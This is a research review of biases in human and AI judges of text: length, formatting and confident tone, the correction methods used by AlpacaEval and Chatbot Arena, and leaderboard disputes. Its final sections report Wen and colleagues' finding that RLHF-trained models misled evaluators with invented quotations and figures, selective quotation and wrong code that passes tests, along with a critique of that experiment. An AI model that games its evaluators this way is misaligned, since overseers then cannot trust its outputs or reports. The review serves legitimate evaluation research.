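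*An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (Xian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared model judges' scores with people's scores for answers of different lengths. On a set of open-ended questions, both sets of scores rose with length, but the models' scores rose more steeply. Unlike people, the models also rarely gave a long answer a low score. This comparison is more useful than the models' trend alone because the human trend gives some idea of how much better the longer answers were. However, the paper is inconsistent about the result, saying in its introduction that model judges have no significant length bias and in its conclusion that they tend to favour longer answers.

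### Length as a training reward

A judge's preference for length matters more when a developer trains a model on the judge's scores. The best-known evidence comes from *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which trained small models with RLHF on three sets of preferences. In the run that used WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230, and the reward model's score rose by 0.82.

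To see how much of the gain came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared scores before and after training within each band. The average gain within bands was 0.02, about 2% of the total, so nearly all the improvement came from longer answers. The share that didn't depend on length was 27% on a set of conversations and 53% on technical questions, where the answers were already near the length limit and couldn't grow much.

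They then replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

The length formula gives a reward of 1 when an answer has exactly the target length, and less as the answer gets shorter or longer. Language models simulating human judges preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to those of the untrained model 56% of the time, compared with 58% when the real reward model was used. On the conversations, the length formula did slightly better than the reward model, with 64% against 63%.

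The simulated judges' own length bias can explain at most part of these win rates. When Singhal and colleagues generated eight answers from the untrained WebGPT model and kept the longest, the answers averaged 141 tokens and the win rate was only 48%. The model they trained on length did better with answers that averaged 118 tokens, so the training had apparently changed something besides length. The penalty for moving too far from the starting model may have discouraged empty repetition, so that the easiest way to write more was to add description.

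The WebGPT reward model had learned little besides length. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the training pairs so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On the conversations, balancing hardly reduced the correlation. The experiments used models with 7 billion parameters and answers of a few hundred tokens at most, so they show that length can dominate training but don't measure how much it affects current systems.

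### Judges that penalise length

Length can also lower a text's score. Automatic judges of translations often list errors and subtract points for each one, so longer translations tend to lose more points for errors that aren't there. If a judge wrongly marks a minor error in one sentence out of ten and subtracts 4 points out of 100 each time, a perfect translation loses 4 points on average if it has ten sentences and 40 if it has 100.

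Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, found this pattern in all six translation judges they tested. They took professional translations, which they assumed to be free of errors, and built passages of one to five consecutive segments, each a sentence or two long. The quality stayed the same as the passages grew, but every judge gave lower scores to the five-segment passages in all ten languages. The drops ranged from 1.5 to 13.5 points out of 100, and the largest was equivalent to the penalty for more than three minor errors.

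Zhang and colleagues traced the length bias of one judge, MetricX-24, to its training data, which contained few long translations without errors. As a result, the judge had learned to associate length with mistakes. Adjusting for length during training largely removed the association.

In the same study, Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of wordiness by generating shorter and longer translations of the same text and keeping 1,759 pairs that two bilingual annotators considered equal in quality. On average, the judges trained specifically to score translations slightly preferred the shorter version. Two small general-purpose models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, were close to neutral. Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the longer version in about 59% of pairs translated from English and 58% of pairs translated into it.

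A judge can therefore mark down a text for covering more material and still prefer the wordier of two versions of the same material. The padding experiments test only the preference for wordiness. To test for a penalty on extra material, a developer can join several error-free sections of a report and compare the score for the combined text with the scores for the separate sections.

With texts that do contain errors, length can have the opposite effect. Domhan and Zhu (2025), in *Same evaluation, more tokens*, asked language models to mark the errors in translated documents. With longer texts, the models marked fewer errors and ranked translation systems less accurately. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues, because a judge can raise false alarms in good text and also overlook real mistakes in bad text. In a long report full of mistakes, the overlooked ones may outweigh the false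 alarms and make the score too high.

Domhan and Zhu largely corrected the problem with two methods, a prompt that focuses the judge on one sentence at a time and further training. Checking the bus report one section at a time should help for the same reason, but the judge would still need the whole report to detect that the grid connection is missing.

### Length-controlled win rates

Researchers can correct a judge's verdicts once they know its length bias. The most widely used method comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 requests. A model judge compares each system's answers with those of a fixed baseline system, and the win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the system's answer. AlpacaEval didn't originally control for length because people had shown similar biases on its data. But once it became a public leaderboard, developers could raise their models' rankings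 just by making them wordier.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(judge prefers the system's answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Q + L)))

Q = (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x

L = φ × tanh(d / s)

Q is the quality term, where θ_m and θ_b are the general strengths of the system and the baseline, γ_x is the difficulty of request x, and the two ψ values allow difficulty to affect the system and the baseline differently. L is the length term, where d is the length of the system's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference over all requests. Each system has its own coefficient φ, which measures how strongly the verdicts depend on length.

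The tanh function runs from −1 to 1 and flattens at both ends, so each extra word counts for less than the one before. If φ is 0.63, an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's has a length term of 0.63 × 0.76 = 0.48. Doubling the difference in length raises the term only to 0.61.

Fitting the regression finds the values that best predict the judge's actual verdicts. The correction then sets L to zero, as if d were zero, and recalculates the probabilities. With Q = 0.2 and L = 0.48, the chance of winning is

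1 / (1 + e^(−0.68)) = 66%

and without the length term it is

1 / (1 + e^(−0.2)) = 55%

The corrected win rate is the average of these probabilities over all requests. It still behaves like a win rate, in that swapping the system and the baseline turns 55% into 45%, and comparing the baseline with itself gives 50%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models to answer either concisely or in as much detail as possible. The table gives win rates in per cent for three of the models. GPT-4 Turbo is also the baseline, so its standard answers score 50% by definition.

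| Model | Raw: concise | Raw: standard | Raw: detailed | Corrected: concise | Corrected: standard | Corrected: detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |

After the correction, Mixtral's win rate was almost the same whether it was prompted for concise or detailed answers, but Claude 2.1's was still 12 points higher with the detailed prompt. Some length bias may have remained, or Claude's detailed answers may have been better.

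The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's, which comes from human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. This increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Agreement with Chatbot Arena is also only indirect evidence about quality, because its voters may have a length bias too.

The correction gave developers a new way to cheat, by cutting answers short wherever their model was doing badly. Those answers would lose, the regression would attribute the losses to length, and setting the length term to zero would remove those losses from the model's score. Dubois and colleagues therefore added a mild penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to length only when the model itself doesn't explain them.

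### What the correction removes wrongly

The regression accounts for an answer's length but not for what the extra words contain. If a system writes longer reports when it has more information to include, and the judge prefers them for that reason, φ will be large even if the judge has no length bias. Setting L to zero then removes credit that the system earned.

In the example, suppose that 0.30 of the 0.48 length term reflects useful content, such as a section on the grid connection, and only 0.18 reflects a preference for length. A fair correction would remove only the 0.18, leaving 0.2 + 0.30 = 0.50, or a win rate of 62%. Removing the whole length term makes the estimate worse, because the corrected figure of 55% is seven points too low, while the raw figure of 66% is four points too high.

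The regression also works poorly when one system always writes much more than the other. It estimates φ by comparing requests on which the system wrote far more than the baseline with requests on which their lengths were similar. If the system's reports are always about 3,000 words longer, there are no requests with similar lengths. The regression then has to extrapolate to equal length, and the result depends heavily on the shape of the curve and the penalty on φ.

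Length control is safest for short answers to everyday requests, where extra length is often padding. Reports vary more in how much they cover, and coverage is part of what a judge should reward. For reports, it is better to publish both the raw and corrected win rates. If the two rates favour different systems, someone needs to read the longer reports to see what the extra words contain.

### Giving each judge its own length effect

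A regression that includes human verdicts can do better, because people provide a comparison for the model judge. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, describe one in Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), *Skewed Score*. (This is Magda Dubois, not Yann Dubois of the AlpacaEval work.) People and model judges compare pairs of texts from several systems, and the regression is

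ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β_pair + β_judge + λ_judge × d

Here p is the probability that a judge chooses the first text, and d is how much longer the first text is than the second. β₀ is the overall tendency to choose the first text, and β_judge is how far a particular judge departs from it. β_pair measures which of the two systems the judges tend to prefer. λ_judge is the length effect for each judge, whether a person or a model.

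The framework is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each λ instead of a single estimate. It also assumes that the judges' length effects come from a common distribution. This pulls the estimate for a judge with few verdicts towards the average, which is useful when each person has read only a handful of reports. One can test whether length matters by fitting the regression with and without the length term and comparing how well each version predicts verdicts not used to fit it.

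| | Length-controlled AlpacaEval | AISI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Whose length effect it estimates | One for each system being evaluated | One for each judge |
| Verdicts | One model judge | People and model judges |
| Effect of extra length | Levels off | Constant for each extra token |
| Main result | A corrected win rate | An estimate of each judge's bias |

AISI's framework also works for scores on a scale, and it can include terms for how lenient a judge is or whether a model judge favours its own answers. But every example in *Skewed Score* uses simulated data, so the paper explains how to measure length bias without showing how much any real judge has.

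A positive λ for a model judge does not prove bias. β_pair accounts for one system being better on average, but not for a particular report being better because it covers more. The length effect picks up that extra quality, just as φ does in AlpacaEval. The fictional researcher in the paper's example therefore goes too far in concluding from a positive λ that the judge chooses longer texts regardless of their quality.

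The difference between the model's λ and the human λ is more informative. If everyone judges the same pairs, useful content in the longer reports should raise both. Suppose that for a typical difference in length, the model judge's effect is 0.48 and the human effect is 0.30, an excess of 0.18. One could set the length term to the human value instead of zero, which gives the 62% from the earlier example.

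This comparison has two weaknesses. In a logistic regression, inconsistent judging shrinks every coefficient, so people might have a smaller λ only because their verdicts are noisier. The comparison also treats the human response to length as correct, but Goldberg and colleagues found that experienced reviewers gave higher ratings to longer text that added nothing new. Giving the same people a padding test would indicate roughly how much of their 0.30 was a preference for length itself.

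## Testing for the effect of style, formatting and confident tone

Style bias is a judge's tendency to favour a text for its formatting, fluency or tone, beyond what these add to its quality. It is harder to test for than length bias. Length can be measured by counting words, but a rewrite that makes a text more fluent may also make it clearer, and one that makes it sound more certain may change what it claims.

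### Rewriting the style and keeping the claims

A good test starts with two versions of each report, one correct and one with a few known errors. The researcher rewrites both in another style, for example by turning plain paragraphs into headed sections with bullet points, which gives four versions. Someone else then lists the claims in each rewrite, and the researcher discards any rewrite that changed a claim or altered the length by more than a few per cent. Each human judge scores one version, picked at random, so nobody can compare them. Suppose the average scores are:

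| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Correct figures | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Wrong figures | 5.5 | 7.2 |

Polish adds 0.8 points to the correct report and 1.7 to the wrong one, so the gap between them shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.6 when both are polished. Polish therefore makes the judges worse at noticing errors, as well as raising scores. If it added the same amount to both, the judges would still rank equally polished reports correctly.

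Certainty is the hardest feature to isolate because changing "the trials suggest" to "the trials prove" also changes the claim about the evidence, so a judge may be right to rate the two versions differently. The safest test uses claims that a source plainly settles, such as the winter loss of range, because hedging them adds no information.

In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler test on model judges that changed only the wrong answers. They used the 620 pairs in JudgeBench, each with one correct answer and one subtly wrong one. A larger model, Qwen2.5 72B, rewrote every wrong answer to appeal to one suspected bias, with instructions to keep its outcome and limit its length. The judge then chose between the answers in each pair, and the researchers compared its error rate with the rate on the original pairs.

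When the rewrites targeted a preference for formatting, the error rate of one judge, Qwen3 8B, rose from 36.6% to 40.5%. This is a net change of about 24 pairs, which is statistically significant only if fewer than about 150 verdicts changed in total. The rewriting also turned some wrong answers into right ones. In a check of three rewritten sets, 8.5% of the supposedly wrong answers matched the correct one, up from 6.6% in the originals. Lai and colleagues consider this 1.9-point increase negligible, but it could account for up to half of the 3.9-point rise in Qwen3 8B's error rate.

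Length also complicates these tests. On another benchmark, rewrites aimed at a mixture of biases raised two judges' error rates by 20 and 22 points. When Lai and colleagues cut the rewritten answers back to their original length, the increases fell to 1 and 3 points. They conclude that length was not the key factor, but the figures fit the opposite conclusion better. However, cutting an answer short can also remove its ending, so the true effect of style may be larger than the remaining increases.

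Lai and colleagues built a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro, by generating 6,200 rewritten pairs and keeping only those that Qwen3 32B misjudged in both orders, which left 1,178 after human checks. GPT-4o was wrong on 74.7% of these pairs, and Doubao Seed 1.6, the best of the five judges tested, was wrong on 20.4%. GPT-4o's errors show that pairs that mislead one model often mislead another. Because the pairs were chosen for having misled a model, the error rates don't measure how often style misleads a judge on ordinary text.

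Rewritten pairs can also help train a judge. Training Mistral 7B on an ordinary set of preferences raised its error rate on a third benchmark comparison from 14.3% to 20.6%, while training it instead on a version of the set with rewritten wrong answers lowered the rate to 13.3%. The researchers had used the same benchmark to find the biases, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere.

### Confident tone and missed errors

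Early evidence that a confident tone hides errors from people comes from *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). The researchers prompted language models to answer more or less assertively and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. The crowdworkers marked fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and were less likely to notice them in assertive answers. The shrinking gap in the table above shows the same pattern.

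Prompting a model for a different tone produces a new answer, which may contain different errors. The comparison with the researchers' annotations accounts for differences in the number of errors, but not for the possibility that assertive answers contained subtler ones. A stricter test would keep the claims fixed and change only how confidently they are stated.

Lai and colleagues identified biases in Qwen2.5 7B, including a tendency to treat information as more accurate when its presentation suggested authority or expertise. This supports the idea that tone can affect judgments of fact, but it concerns one small model and doesn't confirm the result for people.

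### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena can't run a rewriting test on its existing votes, because its users compare whatever two models happen to write. Its organisers adjust for style statistically instead. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that then ran the site, describes the method. It adds four features to the Bradley-Terry model: an answer's length in tokens, and its numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. The chance that answer A beats answer B becomes

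P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B + S)))

S = Σ γ_k z_k

β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models. For each feature k, z_k is the normalised value of (f_A − f_B)/(f_A + f_B), where f_A and f_B are the amounts of that feature in the two answers, and γ_k is how strongly it affects votes. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional, so 520 tokens against 500 hardly counts, while 40 against 20 counts a lot. It also means that one heading against none counts as much as 20 against none.

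The program estimates the models' strengths (β) and the style effects together from the votes, then ranks the models by strength alone. This method assumes that style affects votes in the same way for every model, whereas length-controlled AlpacaEval fits a separate length effect for each system.

Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold phrases. If normalising means dividing by the standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong rival's wins 56% of the time. If it is also one standard deviation higher on each of the other three features, it wins 58% of the time. The three formatting coefficients add up to 0.211 when length is left out and 0.074 when it is included, so about two thirds of the apparent preference for formatting could be a preference for longer answers.

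Small effects on single votes can still move a model many places:

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Some of these changes in rank look larger than they are, because five models were tied for sixth place and a small change in score was enough to separate them. The style features also don't cover other reasons for a vote. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* notes that GPT-4o mini had a distinctive style full of lists and line breaks, but also that Claude refused slightly too many requests. A refusal may lose a vote regardless of how either answer is formatted.

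LMSYS acknowledges that the analysis is observational. Like AlpacaEval's length correction, it may remove credit for useful content, such as an explanation of each step in a reasoning problem.

Style control also can't correct for errors that voters failed to notice. In the invented table, polish adds 1.25 points on average. Subtracting that from both polished reports gives 6.55 for the correct one and 5.95 for the wrong one. The plain, correct report now rightly scores higher than the polished, wrong one, but the gap between the two polished reports is still only 0.6.

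In April 2025, LMArena (now Arena) tried adding emoji and tone to its analysis, using a language model to sort answers into five classes from very negative to very positive. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* gives a coefficient of 0.238 for length and none larger than 0.043 in either direction for tone. In the raw votes, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, though the models that wrote them may also have been better overall. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to requests such as "roast me". The classes describe enthusiasm rather than certainty, so they don't test what Hosking and colleagues found.

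The effects may not carry over to research reports. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in August 2025 Arena made the ordinary Bradley-Terry model the default for ranking answers that use web search, because style affected those votes differently. The web search ranking is probably the closest of Arena's text rankings to judging a report with sources. In May 2026 Arena added corrections for two other biases in a new source of votes: a preference for the answer on the left, and a preference for models from the same company as the earlier replies in a conversation.

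### The dispute over Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. In the launch announcement, Meta cited an Arena score of 1417 and credited it to "an experimental chat version", which was different from the downloadable model. Meta later described that version as a chat-optimised variant it had been experimenting with.

After questions from users, the organisers published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), they said that Meta had not interpreted their policy as they expected developers to, and that it should have made clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They also promised to add the downloadable version and tighten their rules.

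Meta had disclosed that the version of Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena was experimental, so the dispute was about whether the disclosure was clear enough. Readers who saw the score beside the name "Llama 4 Maverick" could easily have assumed that it belonged to the publicly available model. The experimental version also fell in the ranking when LMArena controlled for style and tone, which suggests that these had helped it win votes. The drop doesn't show how much of the difference between the two versions was due to style.

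In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) made a broader complaint about private testing and selective reporting of scores. If a developer tests several versions and publishes only the best score, some of that score is luck, as with choosing the best of 20 prompts. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several unreleased versions. But a developer who wants an early score on the public leaderboard must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release.

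### Model judges, style and model-written text

Style can bias model judges as well as people. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowdworkers, experts and language models to judge answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. The comparison with grammatical errors is better evidence of style bias, because a short answer may lack something the reader needs.

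*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) compared model judges' preferences with direct tests of safety, knowledge and instruction-following. The preferences did not correlate with the test results, and the judges prioritized style over factual accuracy and safety.

Model judges may also favour text written by models. *MAGIC* (Jordan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that marks essays and writes feedback on them. The researchers used 48 practice essays for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, with published scores and commentaries. OpenAI's o4-mini compared the system's feedback with the human commentary on five criteria. To check this judge, two researchers chose the better feedback in 12 pairs, and a third settled their disagreements. The table gives Cohen's kappa for those pairs and how often the judge chose the system's feedback across the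 essays.

| Which feedback is ... | Kappa, two people | Kappa, people's final choice and judge | Judge chose the system's |
|---|---|---|---|
| More relevant to the essay | 0.75 | 0.18 | 71% |
| Better on weaknesses | 0.50 | 0.20 | 80% |
| Better on strengths | 0.31 | 0.31 | 53% |
| More specific and actionable | 0.80 | 0.00 | 100% |
| More helpful overall | 0.53 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Mean | 0.58 | 0.14 | – |

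The two kappas of zero are hard to interpret, because kappa is always zero when one rater never varies, as in Bland's example. But the kappa between the two people shows roughly how often they favoured the system. With 12 pairs, a kappa of 0.526 on overall helpfulness is possible only if one person chose one of the two sources seven times and the other chose it four times. The final human choice must therefore have favoured the system in four to eight pairs, while the judge apparently favoured it in all 12.

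Twelve pairs are far too few to estimate the judge's bias reliably, and the people who labelled them had built the system. They were also judging feedback, not essays. The system's feedback averaged 238 words and the human commentary 198. The commentaries gave less advice on how to improve, which isn't surprising because they were written to explain a score.

Jordan and colleagues conclude that language models prefer feedback from language models, but their other results don't fit a general preference. When Llama 3.3 70B produced the feedback instead of Gemma 3 12B, the same judge preferred the human commentary on weaknesses in 74% of cases and on strengths in 91%. Llama's feedback was shorter and less detailed, and was sometimes written as a letter. The judge seems to have responded to something about Gemma's feedback, perhaps its detail, and not simply to its having come from a model.

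### When style should count

In a 5,000-word report, clear formatting and good prose are part of quality, so a judge who rewards them mostly isn't biased. Headings help a councillor find the section on costs, clear sentences are harder to misread, and a table that puts each figure beside its source makes errors easier to spot. Style control removes credit for these features as well as for decoration, so the original ranking is worth publishing too, as with length control.

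But the objection doesn't justify a higher score for correctness. Judges should give points for style where it helps readers find, understand or check something, but under separate criteria with a stated weight. This separation makes bias easier to recognise. Judges who score a polished version of the bus report higher for organisation and prose may be right, but they are biased if they also score it higher for correctness when every claim is the same.

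Suppose polish raises the scores for organisation and prose from 5 to 9, and each counts for 10% of the total. The overall score rises by 0.8. If the judge's good impression also raises the correctness score from 4 to 6, and correctness counts for 40%, the overall score rises by another 0.8. Half of the total gain is then unearned, and lowering the weight on prose would not remove that half.

Confidence needs a different rule, because more of it isn't better. Judges should look at the evidence first, then reward a tone that fits it and mark down one that is too sure or too timid. For example, a report can state a trial's measured loss of range without hedging, but it should be tentative about winter reliability if the trial ran only from May to September.

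How much style should count depends on what the verdict is for. A company choosing a chatbot for casual conversation has good reason to care which answers people enjoy reading, and the uncontrolled votes measure that directly. A council that will spend money based on a report needs correct figures first, and should use presentation only to choose between reports that have passed a fact check.

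## When the writer is trained on the judge's approval: the RLHF experiment and its disputed replication

In tests for length and style bias, the writer stays fixed, but rewarding a model when judges approve its text changes how it writes. The model may learn to write better texts or to make its mistakes harder to notice. Approval rises in both cases, so only someone who knows which texts are correct can tell the difference.

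Wen and colleagues therefore used tasks with known answers. They asked people to judge language models' outputs from before and after RLHF. People approved more of the outputs from after training, but the share that were correct barely rose. Wen and colleagues use the term U-Sophistry for cases where a model becomes better at misleading evaluators without its developers intending it. In I-Sophistry, researchers induce the behaviour on purpose, for example by telling a model to deceive people or training it on malicious examples. Much of the later dispute is about whether the experiment had produced U-Sophistry or I-Sophistry.

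### The tasks and the rewards

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages that average about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words. For each question, three to five people with no time limit had settled the right answer. Wen and colleagues kept two of the four options, the correct one and the wrong one that had attracted the most votes, so guessing would be right half the time. The model had to choose one and write a short argument for it.

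The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. The model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test.

Both models had 7 billion parameters. Llama 2 answered the questions and DeepSeek-Coder wrote the programs. Each first learned to imitate examples, 531 answers with arguments for Llama and 2,148 programs for DeepSeek-Coder. These were the "before" versions. Wen and colleagues then trained them with reinforcement learning in three separate settings, each with its own reward:

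- For questions, a task-specific reward model imitated people's verdicts on answers with arguments. The verdicts came from an earlier study that set its evaluators no time limit.
- Also for questions, a general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons of the kind that Chatbot Arena collects.
- For programs, there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, and 0 if it didn't.

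The programming reward was meant to simulate human evaluators, who in a pilot had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The reward, based on passing two easy tests, had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between two evaluators. It predicted approval better than true correctness did, which had a correlation of only 0.49 with the same verdicts.

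### The evaluators

Wen and colleagues hired 35 people through Upwork, a freelancing website, to judge the answers. All were native English speakers, and most were teachers, writers, editors or students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. The researchers had started with 45 judges for the answers and 20 for the programs, and dropped those who did badly or were careless during practice, including some who agreed blindly with the model. Those who remained were probably harder to mislead than typical crowdworkers.

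For each dataset, the evaluators judged outputs for 250 problems. They didn't know which version of the model had produced an output, and nobody saw the same problem twice. Evaluators judging answers had the passage on screen and three minutes to decide. At the average reading speed of 238 words per minute, they could read about 710 words in that time, less than a fifth of a typical passage. Evaluators judging programs had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests.

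Evaluators rated their confidence that an output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Only 75% and 100% counted as approval, so 50% ("unsure") counted as a rejection.

Evaluators earned $3 for a correct verdict on an answer and $1.50 for a wrong one. For programs, the pay ranged from $9 for a correct verdict with full confidence to $1 for a wrong one with full confidence. Nobody could earn more just by approving everything, but the pay for programs encouraged overconfidence. An evaluator with an even chance of being right would earn $5 on average by claiming full confidence, $3 by claiming 75% and $2 by choosing "unsure". Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure", and they warn readers not to treat the confidence levels as true probabilities.

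### Approval rose and correctness didn't

The error rate in the table is the share of all verdicts that were wrong. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that people accepted.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
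| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The false positive rate rose by 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 percentage points, so people accepted between 50% and 62% more of the wrong outputs than before training. Wen and colleagues calculated this rate only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed can't explain the rise. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators misjudged 58.5% of answers, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

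The changes in approval and in the judges' error rate together show where the extra approval came from. Each additional approval raises the error rate if the output is wrong and lowers it if the output is correct. If correctness stayed exactly constant, wrong outputs contributed half the sum of the two changes, and correct outputs contributed half the difference (approval minus error).

| Contribution to the change in approval | Wrong outputs | Correct outputs |
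|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +10.8 points | −4.8 points |
| Questions, general reward | +8.4 points | +1.0 point |
| Programs | +14.4 points | −0.1 points |

On programs, essentially all of the gain in approval came from people approving wrong outputs. With the task-specific reward, people also seem to have rejected more of the correct answers, and their judgment worsened by more than the modest rise of 6.0 points suggests.

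The sizes of these effects are uncertain. Wen and colleagues drew 200 of the 250 problems from those that both versions had solved or both had failed, half of each kind, and reweighted the results to represent all problems. Each false positive rate therefore comes from about 100 wrong outputs. If each output received one verdict, the 95% interval runs from about 11 to 38 points for the 24.1-point rise and from about 5 to 32 points for the 18.3-point rise.

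Wen and colleagues compared each person's error rate on the two versions to check whether a few gullible evaluators had produced the averages. The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% on programs. Paired t-tests gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. The result for programs only just passes the usual 0.05 threshold, as one would expect with ten people.

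The evaluators also put at least as much effort into judging the models after training as before. They used the full three minutes on answers from both versions. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety.

### Training on true correctness

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. The question-answering model earned a reward only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only for passing every test. People then judged the outputs for 160 of the original 250 problems.

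Correctness rose this time, while approval rose only slightly or even fell. The false positive rate increased much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. This is good evidence that the imperfect rewards caused the misleading behaviour, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The evidence from questions is weaker than the evidence from programs. On questions, the reward depended only on choosing the right answer, so it didn't train the model to argue well. The model's arguments were generally unconvincing and led evaluators to choose "unsure", which counted as a rejection. The false positive rate may therefore be low partly because the arguments were generally poor. On programs, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy better.

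### How the outputs misled people

Wen and colleagues used the evaluators' written reasons for their verdicts to work out what training had changed. The question-answering model already made up evidence before training, but that evidence was sometimes nonsense or irrelevant to the answer. The trained model's made-up evidence was more convincing. When asked about the effects of open-access publishing, for instance, it invented quotations with precise figures for the gains to national economies, and an evaluator accepted the wrong answer because of those figures.

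The trained model also quoted the passage selectively, which is harder to catch because the quotations are accurate. Its arguments were more consistent than those of the untrained model, which sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Evaluators noticed these reversals. The trained model's errors in causal reasoning were also subtler.

The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator tried, whereas the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one case, the trained model's program misled the evaluator and the untrained model's did not, although they passed 26.8% and 58.3% of the benchmark's tests respectively. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to follow, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so evaluators had to rely on their tests. They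 also contained fewer of the mistakes that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

These cases show how people were misled, but most don't show how often each tactic worked. A report writer with the same habits would support the wrong winter range with an exact figure and a quotation, and remove the contradiction between two sections that might have made a reader suspicious.

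Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity, using an earlier method called a probe. The probe had been tested on a model that researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. Given a random flawed program and a random sound one, it ranked them correctly 99.3% of the time, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model. Success at catching deliberately induced deception may therefore be weak evidence that a method can catch the unintended kind.

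### What the code revealed

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that faults in the training setup may have caused much of the effect. They don't dispute that optimising for human approval can create an incentive to mislead, and they consider the risk plausible, but they object to the claim that Wen and colleagues observed it in a standard RLHF pipeline.

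They had planned to build on the experiment and began by rerunning the original code with the general reward model. As in the original, the reward rose during training and accuracy slipped a little. But the trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, for about 98% of questions. The pre-reinforcement-learning model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5% of the time.

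A model that always answers B will be right about half the time if the correct answers are evenly divided between A and B. Chandna and colleagues put the original model's accuracy at about 52% before training and 50% after it. So Wen and colleagues' report that correctness didn't improve on questions with this reward describes a model that was close to guessing both before and after training.

The code suggested a reason. During training, it cut each passage after 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length, though Llama 2 can take in 4,096. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened passages and asked whether the short version was enough to settle the answer unambiguously. GPT-4o judged the short version insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. With the full passages, it answered 95% of the training questions and 92% of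 the validation questions correctly, so it could do the task well, but its judgments of sufficiency could still be wrong.

These percentages call for some caution because the control model that Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness became more accurate on questions. If it also worked from the shortened passages, they must have contained some useful clues, though a model can beat chance with clues that are far from enough to settle an answer.

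The reward models had even less information, because neither received any of the passage while the writer was training. The task-specific one had also learned to predict people's verdicts without it. The reward models therefore couldn't distinguish real quotations from invented ones and could reward only features such as plausibility and coherence. Since the writer usually couldn't determine the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it, the main way to get a higher reward was to argue persuasively.

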